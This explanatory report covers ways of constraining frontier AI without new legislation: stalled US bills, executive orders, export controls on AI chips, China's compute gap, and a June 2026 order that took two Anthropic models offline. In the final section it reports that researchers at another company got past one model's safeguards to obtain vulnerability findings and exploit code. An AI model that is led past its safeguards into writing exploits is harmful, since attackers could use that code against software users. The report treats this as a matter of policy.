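# Governing frontier AI without new legislation: export controls, contracts, courts, standards and private gatekeepers

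## What does it mean to govern AI without passing a new law?

AI governance is the set of ways that governments, courts, customers and others change how companies build, test and release AI systems. Governments and private parties do this without new laws when they use export licences, purchasing contracts, lawsuits, technical standards and insurance policies, though debate tends to centre on new legislation. Being able to act without a new law matters most for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the companies that build them, because those models change faster than most legislatures work.

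### The sceptical argument

Sceptics of AI governance argue that a statute takes years to draft, negotiate, pass and phase in, while the companies it would restrict lobby over its wording. Frontier developers release new models every few months, so, they say, even a good law would be designed for systems that few people still use by the time it took effect. They conclude that people who worry about AI risk should spend their limited time and money on technical work, such as methods for testing and monitoring models, which is useful whatever politicians do.

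Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, came close to this position in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. He said that in government, "Every line of every law is going to get fought over," and that he had found companies far easier to influence. In farm animal welfare, for example, campaigners funded by Open Philanthropy asked grocers and fast-food chains to pledge to use only cage-free eggs. The companies soon began to agree, sometimes after a protest by a handful of people, and Karnofsky put later compliance at about 50%, maybe more. He added that the method works only where the change costs the company little. Karnofsky works at the frontier developer Anthropic, is married to its president, and called himself "not exactly a neutral party".

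The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, ranked responses to misalignment (the danger that AI systems pursue goals their developers did not intend) by how much political will each one needs. Plan A requires strong international cooperation and allows ten years for safety work. Under Plan B, the US government secures one to three years. Plan C relies only on a leading company's head start of two to nine months, and Plan D relies only on a small team inside a company, with little computing power. Greenblatt would put most effort into the plans that need little political will. Buck Shlegeris (2025), in *Ten people on the inside*, considered what such a team could achieve. Its measures would have to require few resources and cause colleagues little trouble, or the company would reverse them.

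Karnofsky and Greenblatt both still think government has a role. Karnofsky sees no way to reach a low level of risk without government policy, since only common rules would take companies out of a race, and Greenblatt's two most ambitious plans depend on states. The forum post *Defeatism on AI regulation is counter productive* rebuts a more pessimistic view. It describes repeated encounters with people who think that AI treaties are impossible, that national regulation is impossible everywhere, and that law is no longer the right way to control AI.

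Someone can accept that new statutes on frontier AI are hard to get through Congress and still reject the sceptics' conclusion that governing AI is therefore hard. That conclusion follows only if nothing except a new statute can bind a developer.

### How stuck are the legislatures?

The pessimism is well supported in the case of the US Congress. At the end of 2025, the law firm Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2025) listed only one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which covers intimate images published without consent, not frontier models. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). That same week, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill (Solender, 2026,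 *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) attributed the lack of progress to a lack of consensus and President Trump's opposition to regulation.

Congress can introduce an AI bill quickly, but the later steps are harder. On 23 July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, the core of a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. That was seven weeks after the draft, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte, a Republican, has not formally joined the new version.

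As of 4 December 2026, three serious frontier AI bills had been proposed, but none had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

- **The revised FRONTIER Act** (Trahan) prescribes least and sets no binding federal safety standards.
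- **The MONITOR Act** (Senator Adam Schiff) would make developers obtain approval before they release an advanced model.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. They would test models before internal deployment, meaning use within the company, as well as before release. The government could also limit how fast a developer's models gain in capability.

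Of the three bills, only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican backer. Most of its measures would start 18 months after passage, but the Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers to halt a model almost immediately. None of the three would override stronger state laws. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes such an override in the draft Great American AI Act, a three-year bar on state laws that specifically regulate how companies develop AI models.

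Legislatures outside Congress have had more success passing AI laws. In September 2025, California's governor signed SB 53, which requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, that December. The European Union had adopted its AI Act in 2024, with duties that take effect in stages. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank study of state and foreign rules, describes an emerging consensus that developers should write and publish safety frameworks, even while the federal government has fought state regulation. *Defeatism on AI regulation is counter productive* notes that China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore also have AI laws. These laws vary in strength (Japan's 2025 act carries no penalties), but they show that countries can legislate on AI.

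### How an old statute reaches a new technology

Legislatures rarely settle every detail of a law. Congress passes a statute that sets a purpose, names an official or agency to pursue it, and lists that agency's powers and the procedure for using them. The agency writes rules that apply the statute to particular goods or conduct. Its staff apply the rules to individual companies through licences, demands for information and penalties. A company that objects can sue, and judges decide whether the statute gave the agency the power it used. Only the statute needs a vote in Congress, and that vote may have taken place decades ago.

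The government followed this sequence for AI with the Defense Production Act. Congress passed the act during the Korean War so that presidents could steer industry for national defence, and has repeatedly widened its definition of national defence since. Section 705 lets the president collect information from companies, and an earlier executive order had delegated that power to the Commerce Department. In October 2023 President Biden told the department to use it to make developers of large AI models report on their training runs, the results of safety tests, and how they protected their model weights, the learned numbers that let anyone who has them run the model. According to LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a 2024 legal memo, the department was requiring reports by 29 January 2024, three months after Biden's order.

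The memo also notes that officials had mostly used section 705 for one-off surveys of an industry, so open-ended reporting was unusual, and that Republican politicians and some industry groups questioned whether it was legal. The author thought their arguments were weak, but agencies often face this kind of legal risk when they apply old statutes to new technology, and the US Supreme Court has increased that risk. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the justices required clear authorisation from Congress for agency decisions of vast economic and political significance. In *Loper Bright* (2024), they told judges to stop deferring to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute.

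"Without legislation" means without *new* legislation. Every public tool relies on an older statute or on common law, the rules that judges have built up case by case. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls within the Commerce Department, acts under a 2018 statute. The Federal Trade Commission relies on one from 1914, and European data protection authorities rely on a privacy regulation that the EU adopted in 2016. People who sue a developer for negligence or public nuisance may not need a statute. The US government issued an order against two Anthropic models in June 2026 without waiting for Congress to pass any of its AI bills. Insurers and cloud providers, which have no public powers, rely on contract law.

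How much existing law can do is a separate question. Center for American Progress' *How Agencies Can Deploy Existing Statutory Authorities To Regulate Artificial Intelligence* (2024) urged agencies to be ready to use every power they already had. LawAI asked a harder question, whether the government could use existing authority alone to track and license AI hardware and the creation and spread of frontier models. Its short answer was no, although parts of such a regime looked feasible. Gillian Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, argues that law must also build the systems that produce and apply rules, such as a register of frontier models. An agency can stretch an old reporting power to create something like a register, as the Commerce Department did, but the result is easier to challenge and undo than a register created by statute.

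### Rules, orders, licences, contracts and judgments

Agencies do not necessarily act faster than legislatures. *Radical Optionality* observes that regulatory institutions designed for slower technologies struggle to keep up with AI. Speed also depends heavily on which instrument officials choose.

A rule is the closest thing to a statute. It applies to every company within its scope, and breaking it can bring fines or harsher penalties. US agencies normally publish a draft, take public comments, answer them and then issue the final text. This process commonly takes a year or more. An interim final rule takes effect at once, and the agency takes comments afterwards. An agency generally has to go through the draft-and-comment process again to withdraw a rule, so rules tend to last longer than other actions an executive can take alone.

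A president can issue an executive order quickly, and any later president can cancel it just as easily. An order directs federal officials, and it creates duties for companies only where a statute lets those officials impose them, as the Defense Production Act did in 2023. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order asking developers to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, 2026). The arrangement was voluntary and gave officials no authority to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026).

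An agreement without legal force is weaker still on paper. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that on 29 September 2026 the White House announced an accord with AI companies alongside a further executive order, and that the vice president praised working with the industry rather than regulating it. The first deadlines, for four goals of the accord, followed on 3 December. *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026), quoting Semafor, describes the accord as nonbinding. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX are to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December and have set January dates for control standards and board reviews. The accord works much faster than any of the bills would,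 but a company that misses a date breaks no law. It may still hesitate to refuse a government that also grants export licences and signs large contracts. That hesitation may partly explain why Hashim and colleagues describe approval before release, which Schiff's bill would require by law, as in effect the administration's current approach.

Licence decisions concern one company and one kind of transaction. Under the export rules, BIS can also use an is-informed letter to notify a single company that it now needs a licence for a given export. Officials can act within days, without inviting public comment. Exporting without a required licence is an offence, but the same officials can later grant the licence or withdraw the letter.

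Contract terms bind whoever signs them, from the date set in the contract. A government that buys AI services can demand security measures or test results, and a cloud company can forbid certain uses of its machines. A developer that breaks a term usually risks losing the deal, so terms most influence developers that badly need the customer or supplier. A buyer can also use its bargaining power to have safeguards removed.

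A court can issue an injunction, which orders a company to do something or stop doing it, and a company that defies one risks punishment for contempt. A judge can grant a temporary injunction in days or weeks if the claimant shows that waiting would cause harm that money cannot repair. A final judgment often takes years, and an appeal court may suspend it during the appeal. Court orders bind the parties to the case but not other developers, whose lawyers will still consider them when giving advice.

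### Four questions to ask of a constraint

Four questions help distinguish constraints on AI from announcements about it, which are easy to mistake for constraints. Biden's reporting requirement is a convenient case for applying them.

*How soon did it take effect?* The time should be counted up to the day a company had to comply, even if the press release came earlier. The reporting requirement took about three months.

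A constraint is binding if a company that ignores it could lose something definite, such as a licence, a contract or a lawsuit. Biden's requirement meets this test because it had a statute behind it. It could still be challenged in court, though LawAI had not yet seen anyone do so.

*Did it change how developers build or release frontier models?* Many legal victories over technology companies end in a fine or a new privacy notice and leave the product largely unchanged. The 2023 order's reporting duty gave officials information about training and security, but did not require developers to alter a model or hold one back.

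*Did it last?* President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. Courts can also end a constraint, as can the agency that imposed it. Whether a constraint lasted is not always clear, because a developer may continue a testing practice long after the order that prompted it has ended.

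## Have export controls on AI chips constrained frontier AI?

Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, and one American company, Nvidia, designs most of the best ones. Since 2022 the US government has used export law to keep such chips away from Chinese companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did this without a new statute, using rules, letters and licences under a 2018 act. It often acted within weeks, and it reversed several of its own decisions.

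### How a chip comes under US control

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the executive branch regulate sensitive exports to protect national security. It covers exports from the United States, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. BIS applies the act through the Export Administration Regulations, which include a list of controlled items. Advanced AI chips are listed as 3A090, and computers containing them as 4A090.

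A company applies to BIS for a licence to send a listed item to a restricted country. Officials refuse nearly every application reviewed under a "presumption of denial", but an applicant has a chance under case-by-case review. China belongs to Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, and the chip rules treat Macau the same way. BIS can also require a licence because of who the customer is or what the customer plans to do, even if the destination alone would not require one. These end-user and end-use controls usually apply only if the exporter has "knowledge" of the relevant facts, which includes awareness that they are highly probable.

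Factories in Taiwan make most of Nvidia's chips, so controls limited to exports from the United States would not cover them. The foreign direct product rule extends US control to certain goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment, and practically every advanced chip factory depends on American equipment. A chip shipped directly from Taiwan to Shanghai can therefore need a US licence.

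The 2018 act also exempts BIS from having to publish draft rules for public comment, a step that slows most agencies, and from most court review of its rules. BIS can therefore issue or withdraw rules quickly.

To decide which chips are powerful enough to control, BIS relies mainly on total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations per second, in trillions, times the bit length of each operation. Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022, performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second:

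989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 TPP

The chip performs about twice as many 8-bit operations, so its score is the same whichever length the calculation uses.

### From the first rule to the Diffusion Rule

BIS first restricted AI chips in late August 2022, when it told Nvidia and its competitor AMD by letter that they needed licences to sell their best AI chips to China. A general rule followed on 7 October, covering chips that scored at least 4,800 on the measure now called TPP and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's A100, with a TPP of about 5,000, met both tests. Nvidia then designed the A800 for Chinese buyers, which calculated as fast as the A100 but had slower connections, and later did much the same with the H100.

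BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed that route a year later. The new rule dropped the connection test and added one for performance density, which relates a chip's score to its size. It also required licences for sales to Chinese-headquartered companies outside China. Nvidia responded with the H20. It scored about 2,400, half the main limit, but its fast memory made it useful for running models.

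Two further rules dealt with China's ability to make its own chips. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) tightened controls on chip-making equipment and on high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI processor. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) required chip factories to check their customers more closely. A factory had to presume that an advanced processor was a controlled AI chip unless it could show otherwise.

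In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued its most ambitious rule, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. This BIS rule, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, extended chip licensing to the whole world. It sorted countries into tiers with different restrictions and gave data centre operators that met security conditions a way to get easier access as "validated end users", according to AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*. The rule also put the weights of some AI models on the control list for the first time. The new entry, 4E091, covered closed-weight models (those whose developers keep the weights private) trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

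Exporters did not have to comply with most of the rule until 15 May 2025, according to *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, so the control on model weights never bound anyone in practice.

The text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months and caused confusion. The Diffusion Rule had moved the 2023 licence requirement for Chinese companies abroad, a central part of the China controls, into one of its own provisions, and for a year exporters could not tell whether BIS had suspended that requirement too. BIS did not clarify until 31 May 2026 that the requirement had not been suspended (Wise, Leonard and Young, 2026, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*).

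### The H20 and H200 reversals

In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence for the H20, and the company wrote off billions of dollars in inventory and commitments. By July the government had agreed to grant licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give it 15% of the revenue from the licensed sales. China had been withholding materials that American manufacturers need, and SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the chip sales were necessary to restart those shipments.

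The same pressure led BIS to suspend another rule that autumn. On 29 September 2025 BIS extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to the affiliates they own. Six weeks later, its *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) put the extension on hold for a year. This was part of a deal in which China agreed to issue general licences for exports of rare earths, gallium and germanium, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion*. Both governments had recognised that a control BIS can lift at will is useful in negotiations.

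The H200 was a larger concession, since it calculates as fast as an H100 and has more memory. After a summit with President Xi Jinping in 2025, President Trump said he would allow sales to approved Chinese customers. In January 2026 BIS replaced its presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Sellers had to check their customers, have the chips independently tested, and limit sales to China to half their US volume. The chips also had to pass through the United States so that the government could collect a 25% tariff (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026).

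The concession applied only to chips going from the United States to China or Macau. BIS kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies elsewhere, so a Chinese developer was more likely to get a licence for an H200 in Shanghai than for one in Kuala Lumpur.

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200 product family to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. It then stopped, and its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, gave no reason, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). American licensing policy had not changed. In *AI*, the newsletter writer Parekh (2026) cites *New York Times* reporting that the Chinese government had been blocking imports of Nvidia chips and pressing companies to buy domestic ones.

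### The rule of 19 November 2026

Until November 2026, Chinese companies that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could often rent them. BIS had advised in 2009 that providing computing capacity over a network is not an export, and repeated this in 2014. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that data centres outside China could therefore serve Chinese customers with chips that nobody could ship to them without a licence.

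US officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of passing Nvidia chips to China, and the case drew more attention to overseas data centres. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, cites reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, and says that some of the chips may have reached China. Nobody has established how many did. Smuggling chips is illegal, while renting access to them overseas usually was not, but both can use the same Southeast Asian data centres.

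BIS filed an interim final rule on 16 November that took effect three days later. The most thorough account is a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule mostly leaves the old advice on cloud computing in place and regulates the hardware instead. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips, anywhere in the world, now needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another D:5 country.

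"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, the combined score of the chips serving those customers. In H100s:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips score about 2.5 times as high, so about 300 of them, or a little over four of Nvidia's standard 72-chip racks, reach the limit. A Chinese start-up could still rent enough chips to run a product or train a small model without triggering the rule, but far too few to train a frontier model.

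Several provisions make the limit harder to avoid. BIS counts linked data centres together if they share resources and balance work as a single system, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by spreading a customer's computing across several buildings. A change of use after delivery also counts, even if the current holder of the chips took no part in the original sale. Building American chips into a foreign-made machine does not avoid the limit either, because the usual exemption for products with a small share of US content does not apply.

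Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. If they continue without one, they "face future export restrictions", which could cut them off from new American chips. The rule exempts the kind of recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule's assertions about the legal status of earlier remote-access arrangements are contestable.

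The second main change is that exporters now need licences for physical shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS considers the risk of diversion higher than normal. Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that buyers with an American headquarters are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports. Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or further licence rules.

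The rule also formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule, including the entry for model weights. BIS kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, and much of the new system would fail without that reach.

BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, who had never seen BIS issue a rule it did not write. Officials close to the president had evidently decided to act, and the 2018 law let them do so almost at once.

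### A three-day rule and a nineteen-month bill

Members of Congress had tried to close the same gap by statute with the Remote Access Security Act, introduced in the House on 7 April 2025. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to The Lobby's bill tracker, *Remote Access Security Act*, and it went to the Senate Banking Committee. In June 2026 another tracker, Congress Docket's *Remote Access Security Act*, still listed the bill's arrival in the Senate that January as the last action. BIS's rule took effect more than nineteen months after the bill was introduced and ten months after the House passed it.

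This comparison slightly overstates how quickly BIS acted. The agency took three days to put a finished rule into force, but it had known since 2009 that its controls did not cover cloud computing, and it had restricted AI chips since 2022 without closing the gap. Wiley's lawyers call the rule "long-awaited". The executive branch could delay as long as Congress did, but it could act immediately once it had decided to.

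The bill would also have given BIS a firmer legal basis for controlling remote access. *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025), a press release from Senator Dave McCormick's office on the Senate version, notes that the 2018 act does not explicitly address remote access. The bill would have let BIS directly control foreigners' access over a network. Under the rule, BIS can control that access only through the chips, so it has to tie each case to an export, a re-export, a transfer or an operator's future supply.

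### How much computing power China has

The controls have left Chinese companies with far less computing power than their American competitors. The research group Epoch AI has produced some of the most detailed estimates. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) examines a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia that is probably one of the largest AI data centres in China. Huawei is China's biggest AI chip developer, and its AI chips are called Ascend.

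Cottier and Bye bought satellite images and counted the cooling units on and around the buildings. A building can use only as much power as its cooling can remove as heat, so they estimated electrical capacity from the type, size and number of units. They excluded one zone that had too little cooling for modern AI servers. They identified which of the other buildings were running from signs such as water vapour over the cooling towers and fans blurred by motion. They then used Huawei's estimated chip sales, with a four-month lag for installation, to work out which chips were inside.

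The result was about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs, together equal to about 81,000 H100s (90% confidence interval: 36,000 to 141,000). That gives Horinger about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, or about 12% at the top of the interval. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028.

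Cottier and Bye searched China's main data centre hubs and found only two other sites likely to match this one. But China does not seem to lack buildings or electricity. In *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) count more than 24 gigawatts of data centre capacity of all kinds in China and 56 in the United States, a much smaller gap than the one in AI chips.

Production figures support the same conclusion. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Nvidia will produce about 25 times as much computing power as Huawei in 2026. The full report from Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million chips, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, while Nvidia will make 5.9 million, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei's total is less than 4% of Nvidia's, and 6% at the ends of the confidence intervals most favorable to Huawei. These figures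 compare the chips' rated performance, and Huawei's weaker software probably makes the real gap wider.

Huawei's main shortage in 2026 is high-bandwidth memory, which BIS placed under export controls in December 2024. Of the 1.5 million chips, about 510,000 depend on memory from foreign stockpiles or smugglers. With Chinese-made memory alone, Huawei's output could stay near 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Epoch estimates that if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as its whole domestic supply in 2028, it would still reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output. By then the shortage would be shifting from memory to the chips themselves, because controls on lithography machines keep Chinese factories from printing transistors as small as those made in Taiwan.

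The gap is hard to explain without the controls, since they restrict the parts that Huawei lacks. Some restricted parts have still reached Huawei. A teardown of the Ascend 910C, its leading chip of 2025, found processor dies from Taiwan's TSMC and memory from South Korean manufacturers.

Huawei's output does not show how much computing power Chinese developers can use, because they also rent chips abroad. Before the November rule, nothing capped these rentals, and cloud providers did not publish figures, as *How Much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* notes. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argued that the US government could not know how Chinese companies used American chips unless it required cloud providers to identify their customers.

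### Why Chinese models stayed close

Chinese models are months behind the frontier, though they would be years behind if access to chips alone determined the gap. Parekh, citing the technology publication *The Information*, reports that researchers at the Chinese developer DeepSeek put the gap at about three to six months in October 2026. Everlyn and colleagues go further and place China at the frontier, citing the open-weight models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3.

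Rented chips explain part of this. Moonshot AI, the developer of Kimi K3, got the vast majority of its access to Nvidia chips through data centres outside China, and those chips were vital to training the model. Smuggling had been another source but became harder after a US crackdown in about late 2025, and renting then became the more popular route. Chinese companies also used distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. This gives a developer some of the benefit of an American company's training run without buying the chips for it.

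DeepSeek's researchers thought the gap could widen to nine months, and Parekh presents their estimate as part of a wider American squeeze. But it depended on Chinese companies losing access to distillation, which Anthropic and OpenAI had begun to police more aggressively in September. The estimate predates the November rule and does not measure the effect of chip controls.

Within days, the rule led Moonshot to drop a planned $150 million deal to use Blackwell chips in Indonesia. Other Chinese developers may still find ways around it, such as renting chips through companies that hide who their customers are. No model trained wholly under the new restrictions exists yet.

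DeepSeek's experience with Huawei chips suggests that the controls slowed Chinese developers as well as raising their expenses. According to SemiAnalysis, using Huawei chips delayed the training of DeepSeek's next model in 2025, and DeepSeek ran most of its existing services on Western hardware. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as buggy and poorly documented. Epoch AI expected developers to keep preferring Western chips for training, but to accept the drawbacks of Chinese ones when they had no alternative.

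Chinese companies are now using more Chinese-made chips. DeepSeek reportedly plans to install 160,000 of Huawei's new Ascend 950DT chips at a data centre in Inner Mongolia (Hart, 2026, *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030*). Each delivers about half the performance of an H100, so the installation would equal about 80,000 H100s, roughly the size of Horinger today. It would take half of the 950DTs that Epoch expects Huawei to make in 2026. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines that claim alongside leaked remarks by DeepSeek's founder.

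### Did the controls buy time or build up a competitor?

Supporters of the export controls say the controls bought the United States time. The Council on Foreign Relations article *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would give it more AI computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029. Epoch's estimates support the general point, since three million H200s would equal more than three times Huawei's 2026 output. The article also claims that even if Huawei increased production a hundredfold by 2027, its output would be less than half of Nvidia's. That is harder to accept, because Epoch's estimates imply that a 25-fold increase would match Nvidia's entire 2026 output.

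Critics reply that Chinese companies that cannot rely on American chips have a strong incentive to buy from Huawei, help fix its software and fund its next generation of chips. Nvidia's Jensen Huang argued in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market was a disservice to the United States. Hart reports that Chinese buyers avoid American chips even when licences exist, and that China plans to invest $532 billion in computing over five years. If Chinese developers switch permanently to Huawei's software, they may not return to American chips even if the controls are later lifted.

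The two sides often talk about different controls. A ban on selling finished chips gives Huawei customers, while a ban on selling memory and chip-making equipment limits how many chips it can deliver to them. At present the second effect is stronger. Huawei shelved its plans to sell AI chips abroad in September 2026 because it could not meet demand at home (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). Since Huawei already sells every chip it can make, it gains little in the short run when a competitor leaves the market.

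The critics' case is stronger over a longer period, because Chinese chipmakers accumulate revenue and experience. But China's government wanted domestic chips before 2022 and continued to promote them when Nvidia had permission to sell. Looser controls would probably have slowed the switch to Huawei without preventing it, and would have given Chinese developers much more computing power in the meantime. The frequent reversals may have combined the worst effects of loose and strict controls, because they let some chips through while reminding Chinese buyers that the supply could end without warning.

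On the available evidence, the controls have greatly limited China's computing power and somewhat delayed its models. Nobody has measured that delay separately from the effects of money, talent and distillation, but China's overall lag of three to six months limits how large it could be.

### American developers

Chip controls restrict who can get chips, but they do not require an American developer to test a model, secure its weights, report an accident or delay a release. The November rule exempts American-headquartered buyers from the new licence requirement in the five added countries. BIS came closest to regulating frontier developers through the chip rules with the Diffusion Rule's entry for model weights, which would have restricted where developers could send their weights but not how they built or used models at home. The repeal removed that entry, but BIS kept its general power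 under the 2018 act to control software and technology.

The controls could still make safety work easier indirectly. Greenblatt's Plan C, for example, depends on a leading company's head start, and slowing a Chinese competitor would lengthen that lead. But an American company could lawfully use the extra time to build a more capable model instead. Its closest competitors are also mostly other American companies, which the chip rules do not slow down.

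## Can the US government hold back an AI model under laws it already has?

The 2018 act that authorizes the chip controls also covers software and technology, and in June 2026 the Commerce Department used it to restrict AI models. A letter to Anthropic took two of the world's most capable models offline within hours. Commerce withdrew the restriction eighteen days later, and no court decided whether it was lawful.

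### The 2023 reporting duty

The government's earlier attempt to apply an old statute to frontier developers was much milder. In 2023 it used the Defense Production Act to impose a reporting duty, which mainly covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and gave officials no power to stop a release.

In September 2024 BIS proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly. BIS never issued a final version, so the duty to report still depended on President Biden's order and ended with it in January 2025.

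### The letter of 12 June

On Tuesday 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. It made Fable 5 available to the general public with strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block apparent requests for help with a cyberattack. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model, and all but the most skilled human experts, at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities.

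At 5:21 p.m. that Friday, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Such a letter applies whether or not the exporter knows of a forbidden user or use. This one immediately required Anthropic to have a licence to give any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model, in the United States or abroad. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which relays Bloomberg's account of the letter.

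Lutnick had not restricted American users, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Export law gives the government a way to keep a model from foreigners, but a developer that could verify nationality might have kept serving Americans.

### The government's reasons and Anthropic's objections

On the day of the letter, an administration official gave the news site Axios several reasons. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* reports that another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos, or found a way past its safeguards. The administration had asked Anthropic to pause the release, without success. The official wanted the model locked down until the government had strengthened its own systems, which might take a few weeks.

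The other company was Amazon. Its researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. A senior official also complained that Anthropic's handling of the problem had damaged the government's trust, according to Lawrence (2026) in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) describes a further worry that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company.

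Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, defended the decision before a House committee in July. A member asked about a *Wall Street Journal* report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had warned the White House. Kessler would not confirm the report. According to S&P Global (2026), he said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. He said such assessments were the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the Commerce Department.

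Anthropic disputed the evidence on the night it received the letter. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Security staff do this every day. No tester had yet found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. The company also argued that no developer can currently prevent every jailbreak, so applying the same standard to every developer would halt nearly all new releases.

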